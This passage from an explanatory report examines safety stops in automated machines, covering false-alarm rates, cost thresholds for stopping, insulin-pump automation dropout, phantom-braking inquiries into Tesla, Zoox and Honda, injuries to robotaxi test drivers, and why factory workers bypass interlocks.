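Some of these remedies lengthen the queue because they add time to each request. Suppose recording a view first raises the time per request in the earlier example from 60 seconds to 90. The 50 assistants then handle about 33 requests a minute, and the last car in line after ten minutes waits 26 minutes instead of 14. A company that wants careful answers has to employ more people or send them fewer questions.

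### What a usable reset needs

The person at the controls needs to know why the machine stopped. The "Malfunction 54" message should have included a warning that the dose might have been far too high and that nobody should restart the beam before checking the patient. With learned software, the cause of an error is often hard to identify from the machine alone, and Waymo needed data from its whole fleet to find out why its cars were passing school buses. But the machine can still show which monitor tripped, what it measured and which readings might be wrong. A nurse or remote assistant can use that information to decide whether to resume in that situation, while engineers investigate why the model failed.

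Someone has to test whatever caused the stop before the system restarts. The calibration checks at Tyler were competent, but they missed the fault because they didn't include quick edits to a prescription. Staff should assume that a fault they can't reproduce is still there. Learned controllers that record their inputs have one advantage, because engineers can replay the same scene or the same patient's readings and see whether the error recurs. When diagnosis takes too long, the system could restart with tighter limits, such as a lower maximum speed or a smaller permitted change of dose.

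The person also needs the authority to refuse a reset, and a realistic alternative to it. A radiotherapy operator with a full waiting room and no second machine will be tempted to press P and continue, whatever the rules allow. A hospital could require a physicist's approval after any stop that might involve an overdose, and tell staff that nobody will be blamed for the cancelled appointments. Remote assistants would need similar protection from targets for how many requests they answer per hour.

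Finally, there must be enough staff to handle many stops at once. Suppose a network fault puts six infusion pumps on one ward into fallback, and the only free nurse needs four minutes to check and reset each one. She reaches the last patient after 20 minutes. That delay is fine for a painkiller, but it could be much too long for an unstable patient whose blood-pressure drug is running at a fixed rate, so she needs a list that puts that patient first.

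A regulator could use this to limit the number of cars in a fleet. If each car might need help every ten minutes in a citywide emergency, 50 assistants who each handle one request a minute can support 500 cars. To put more cars on the road, the company would have to hire more assistants or show in a drill that its cars need help less often.

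## What unnecessary stops cost

Dangerous faults are rare in a well-built machine, so a monitor sensitive enough to catch nearly all of them will mostly be stopping machines that are working properly. These unnecessary stops create much of the work for the staff who reset the machines.

### Why most stops are false alarms

Suppose a machine develops a dangerous fault once in 10,000 hours of use. Its monitor detects 99% of these faults, but it also stops the machine by mistake once every 1,000 hours. In 10,000 hours it therefore makes 0.99 justified stops on average and 10 false ones. The share of stops that are justified is:

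0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 10) = 0.09, or 9%

About ten in every eleven stops are unnecessary, even though the monitor misses only one fault in a hundred. The machine works properly almost all the time, so there are far more chances for a false alarm than for a true one.

Better detection barely raises the share of stops that are justified. Even if the monitor caught every fault, the share would be only 9.1%. Cutting false stops to one in 10,000 hours would raise it to 50%. Making the machine more reliable lowers the share. If dangerous faults became ten times rarer and the monitor stayed the same, only 1% of stops would be justified, and staff would have more reason to distrust the alarm even though the machine was safer.

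A second check before the stop can greatly reduce unnecessary stops. Suppose a second monitor also detects 99% of faults but confirms only 1% of the first monitor's false alarms. If the two make errors independently, about 91% of stops are now justified, and the share of missed faults rises only from 1% to 2%. However, the second check takes time, and two learned monitors may well make the same mistakes.

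### When a stop is worth its cost

Even a monitor that is usually wrong can be worth obeying. Suppose a stop costs S whether or not there is a fault, and averts harm M if there is one. If *p* is the probability of a fault, stopping averts an expected harm of *p* × M, so it is worthwhile when:

*p* > S ÷ M

After an alarm from the monitor in the example, *p* is 9%, so a stop is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is more than about 11 times its cost.

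The same monitor may therefore need different settings on different machines. The costs below are invented, on a scale where the harm averted is always 1,000:

| Machine and type of stop | Cost of the stop | Stop if the probability of a fault exceeds | Response to a 9% alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot parked at its charger, kept still | 1 | 0.1% | Keep it still |
| Car on a motorway, stopped in its lane | 200 | 20% | Don't stop in the lane |
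| Ventilated patient, ventilation stopped | 1,000 or more | Never | Keep ventilating |
| The same patient, automatic control replaced by fixed settings | 20 | 2% | Switch to fixed settings |

Many monitors calculate a score and trigger a stop when it exceeds a set level. An engineer can set that level low for the parked robot, accepting many false stops to catch a few more faults. The level should be much higher for a vehicle on the motorway.

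The car could also slow down instead of stopping in the lane. Suppose slowing costs a tenth as much as stopping and averts half the harm. Slowing is then worthwhile above a probability of 20 ÷ 500, or 4%. Stopping costs another 180 and averts another 500, so it is better than slowing only above 180 ÷ 500, or 36%. At 9%, the car should slow down and perhaps head for the next exit.

Putting real numbers into this rule is difficult, partly because false stops and missed faults harm different people. A false stop delays passengers and endangers the driver behind, while a missed fault may kill a pedestrian. The rule also treats each stop as a separate event, but after enough false stops people may switch off the monitor or stop using the machine.

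### Insulin systems that kept asking for help

Automated insulin systems provide some of the best evidence on how people respond when automation keeps handing work back to them. The FDA approved the first commercial hybrid closed-loop system, Medtronic's 670G, in September 2016 (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019, *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*). The system is called hybrid because in Auto Mode the pump adjusts the background flow of insulin, but users still have to enter their carbohydrates and blood glucose for mealtime doses.

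When the system leaves Auto Mode, the pump returns to preset rates, so the patient still gets insulin. This is a minor disruption for a medical device, and most of the burden is responding to the alert and restarting the automation. The controller uses formulas that engineers designed rather than a learned model, so the studies are evidence about people's tolerance for interruptions, not about AI errors.

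*Closed-loop systems*, a 2024 review, reports that 33% of adults had stopped using the 670G insulin pump after 12 months, and 30% of children after six months. The main reasons were sensor errors, too many alarms, and too much work with calibrations and finger-prick tests. In a study at Boston Children's Hospital, nearly a fifth of first-time users stopped, mostly because they had trouble meeting the system's technical demands, according to the Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019).

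Some patients who kept the system used its automation less over time. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* (Vijayanand, Stevenson and colleagues, 2022) followed 71 children on hybrid closed-loop systems. Ten of them stopped, and time in automatic mode fell from 78% to 63% within six months.

The widely reported figure of about 50% for young people's use of Auto Mode is ambiguous. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) reports that about half of the young people in a US study were still using Auto Mode after six months. But *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes*, a review, describes use falling to an average of 50% in some younger groups, which could mean that most of them still used the automation about half the time.

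Interruptions can't fully explain why people stop using the automation, because older people used it more on the same device. The limbic describes a US study of 276 people prescribed the 670G. Those aged 26 to 49 kept the automation on 79% of the time, and those over 60 kept it on 85% of the time, with little change over a year. Users under 26 started at 71%, and their use declined. The psychological review mentions another group of adults in which 31% never turned the automation on, so frequent exits can't have been their reason for not using it.

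### Did fewer interruptions keep more users?

In the FLAIR trial of adolescents and young adults, Medtronic's 780G produced fewer alerts than its predecessor, the 670G, and kept glucose in the target range for longer, according to *New closed-loop insulin systems*.

The newer system still left automatic mode 1.2 times a week per person in its main trial, as *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports. The most common causes were:

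- The user switched the automation off (0.3 exits a week).
- A temporary fixed-rate mode timed out because the sensor needed calibrating (0.3).
- The same mode timed out because the sensor had expired (0.2).

About a quarter of the exits happened overnight, which is roughly one disturbed night every three weeks. Adolescents had 1.6 exits a week and adults had 1.1.

*Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* reports that 4,120 people in everyday use averaged 0.9 exits a week from automatic mode and spent 94% of their time in it. The system started 0.4 exits a week, or about one every 420 hours, and users started the rest. People evidently tolerate a system that interrupts them more often than the monitor in the earlier calculation, at least when the interruption causes little trouble and they can see why it happened.

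The 94% is encouraging, but it is an average over people who use the system and can miss those who have abandoned it, so it doesn't measure retention. The 780G improved glucose control as well as reducing alerts, so people may have liked it for the better control.

Loop is an open-source system that people set up themselves. Of 558 participants in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, 15 (3%) reported giving it up within six months. Another 62 stopped sending data for unknown reasons, so the true share could be as high as 14%. Even that is well below the figures for the 670G, although lost connections were the most common complaint about Loop. People who set up their own system are probably more motivated to put up with such problems.

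Alarms can lead people to stop using a device, even one that only monitors. In *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring on HbA1c*, 25 of 75 children stopped using their glucose monitors within two years. Seven of them cited excessive alarms, the most common specific reason. Other people keep the device but ignore its alarms. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a 2025 review, cites an anonymous survey in which about a quarter of parents and caregivers admitted not responding when a child's monitor sounded repeatedly.

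### Phantom braking

Drivers call it "phantom braking" when a car slows suddenly with nothing in its way. The car usually brakes because its software has wrongly perceived a danger ahead, not because it has detected a fault in itself. The driver behind still faces the same problem as with any other false stop.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into Tesla's cars in February 2022 after more than 300 complaints of unexpected braking. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), drivers using features such as adaptive cruise control said their cars braked without warning, often several times in one drive. When the inquiry closed in June 2026, it covered 695,000 cars and 25,900 incidents, or about one incident for every 27 cars, but NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records no crashes or injuries.

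The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Some of the slowdowns coincided with Tesla's move in mid-2021 from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone. Tesla released software changes in early 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. The regulator closed the inquiry, citing a "low demonstrated hazard", but said this was not a finding that no defect existed.

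This is good evidence that brief, moderate braking rarely causes a crash when a driver can override it. The drivers usually pressed the accelerator, and the cars didn't stop completely or leave their lanes. A driverless car has nobody to press the accelerator, so the result is much weaker evidence about a robotaxi that brakes to a stop.

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) covered 258 vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and found that hard braking had contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes motorcyclists, and three caused injuries. Zoox acknowledged in its recall notice that its software might have wrongly predicted a collision and braked unnecessarily hard. NHTSA closed the case after Zoox presented data showing that an update had resolved the problem. Zoox had a worse record than Tesla with far fewer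 vehicles, but comparing their rates directly would be unfair, because Zoox tests in cities and companies must report many crashes involving automated vehicles, whereas much of the Tesla evidence came from drivers who chose to complain.

Automatic emergency braking can also be harmful when it activates by mistake. In 2024 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, upgraded an inquiry covering about 3 million Hondas (Carrier Management, 2024). It counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that "may relate" to the problem. Honda suggested that some customers didn't understand the system's limitations, but many customers complained that dealers had called the braking normal. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes a second inquiry, into 295,125 other Hondas, which began with 475 reports and three alleged crashes. These figures are allegations, and they don't show how many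 crashes the same systems prevented, which a regulator would need to know before making the systems less sensitive.

### Test drivers hurt by sudden stops

A stop can injure people inside the car even if nothing hits it. In 2026 TechCrunch examined US workplace-safety records and found at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Kuai Keji, reports 16 at Waymo's driving contractor and up to eight at Zoox. The injuries included whiplash, sprains and back pain.

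Hard braking caused many of the test drivers' injuries. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes a driver in Phoenix who couldn't work for more than 150 days after his car braked for no known reason. Some Zoox cars stopped abruptly in what the company calls a "nogo" event, a trip in the strict sense, in which the automated system shuts down completely in response to an internal problem. A Zoox employee said this could happen at high speed. The system may have been right to give up control in some of these cases, but an abrupt halt can injure people in the car.

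Other injuries shouldn't be attributed to unnecessary stops. One Waymo braked hard because children were in its path, and the test driver needed 175 days off work. In another case, a rapidly turning steering wheel caught a driver's hand.

The records also don't give a rate. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that injuries rose as the companies, Waymo in particular, drove more test miles. Both companies responded that their test fleets had covered millions of miles. The data cover employees, so they don't show how often passengers get hurt, and many of the test cars were modified ordinary models such as Toyota Highlanders. The records do show that S is not zero, even for a healthy adult sitting in the front seat and watching the road.

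### Why people bypass a safeguard

Short safety stops can add up to a lot of lost time when they happen often. For example, an interlocked guard on a factory machine cuts the power when someone opens it. If material jams 40 times a shift and each stop and restart takes 30 seconds, the stops take up 20 minutes a shift. A worker with a production target can get that time back by taping down the switch, but the machine then keeps running whenever someone reaches in, and it can catch their hand.

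The worker compares the 20 minutes lost today with an injury that may never happen. The employer's incentives can also favor the bypass, especially if managers praise high output and don't ask how workers achieved it. Punishing the worker leaves the reason for the bypass in place. A feed that jams less often, or a tool for clearing jams from outside the guard, would remove most of that reason.

A very sensitive monitor can provide less protection than a less sensitive one if its false stops lead more users to switch it off. Suppose one monitor detects 99% of dangerous faults, but 30% of users switch it off because of false stops. Across all users, it catches about 69% of faults. A second monitor detects only 90%, but just 5% of users switch it off, so it catches about 86%.

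Designers might prevent users from switching off a monitor, in a driverless taxi for example, but people can still stop using the machine. A patient who gives up an automated insulin system goes back to managing insulin by hand. Passengers can take another taxi, which gives the operator a commercial reason to make the monitor less sensitive.

### The case for stopping often anyway

Frequent stops are easiest to defend when a system is new, because nobody yet knows how often it fails and the engineers' estimate may be far too low. Engineers can also examine the record of each stop to learn which alarms were false and adjust the monitor. Waymo did roughly this with its early confirmation requests, which it later reduced. Frequent stops are much harder to defend if nobody reviews them, or if the company never sets a date for doing so.

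The stronger argument for tolerating false stops is that some harm is irreversible. Suppose a false stop delays a passenger by ten minutes in a safe parking bay, while a missed fault could kill someone. Even if only 1% of stops are justified, passengers lose about 17 hours in total for each fault caught. Most people would accept that trade-off, and a regulator could reasonably insist on it.

But this assumes the car stops in a parking bay. If each stop leaves it in a live lane, the false stops can kill people too, and a hundred of them may be more dangerous than the fault. The designer of a very sensitive monitor therefore has to make the stop itself low-risk, for example by slowing the car gently and getting it off the road first. When an insulin pump stops automatic control, the stop already does the body little harm, but the user loses time and sleep. A pump that resumed automatic control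 by itself once the sensor's readings were reliable again would spare the user much of this burden, whereas a lockout would add to it.
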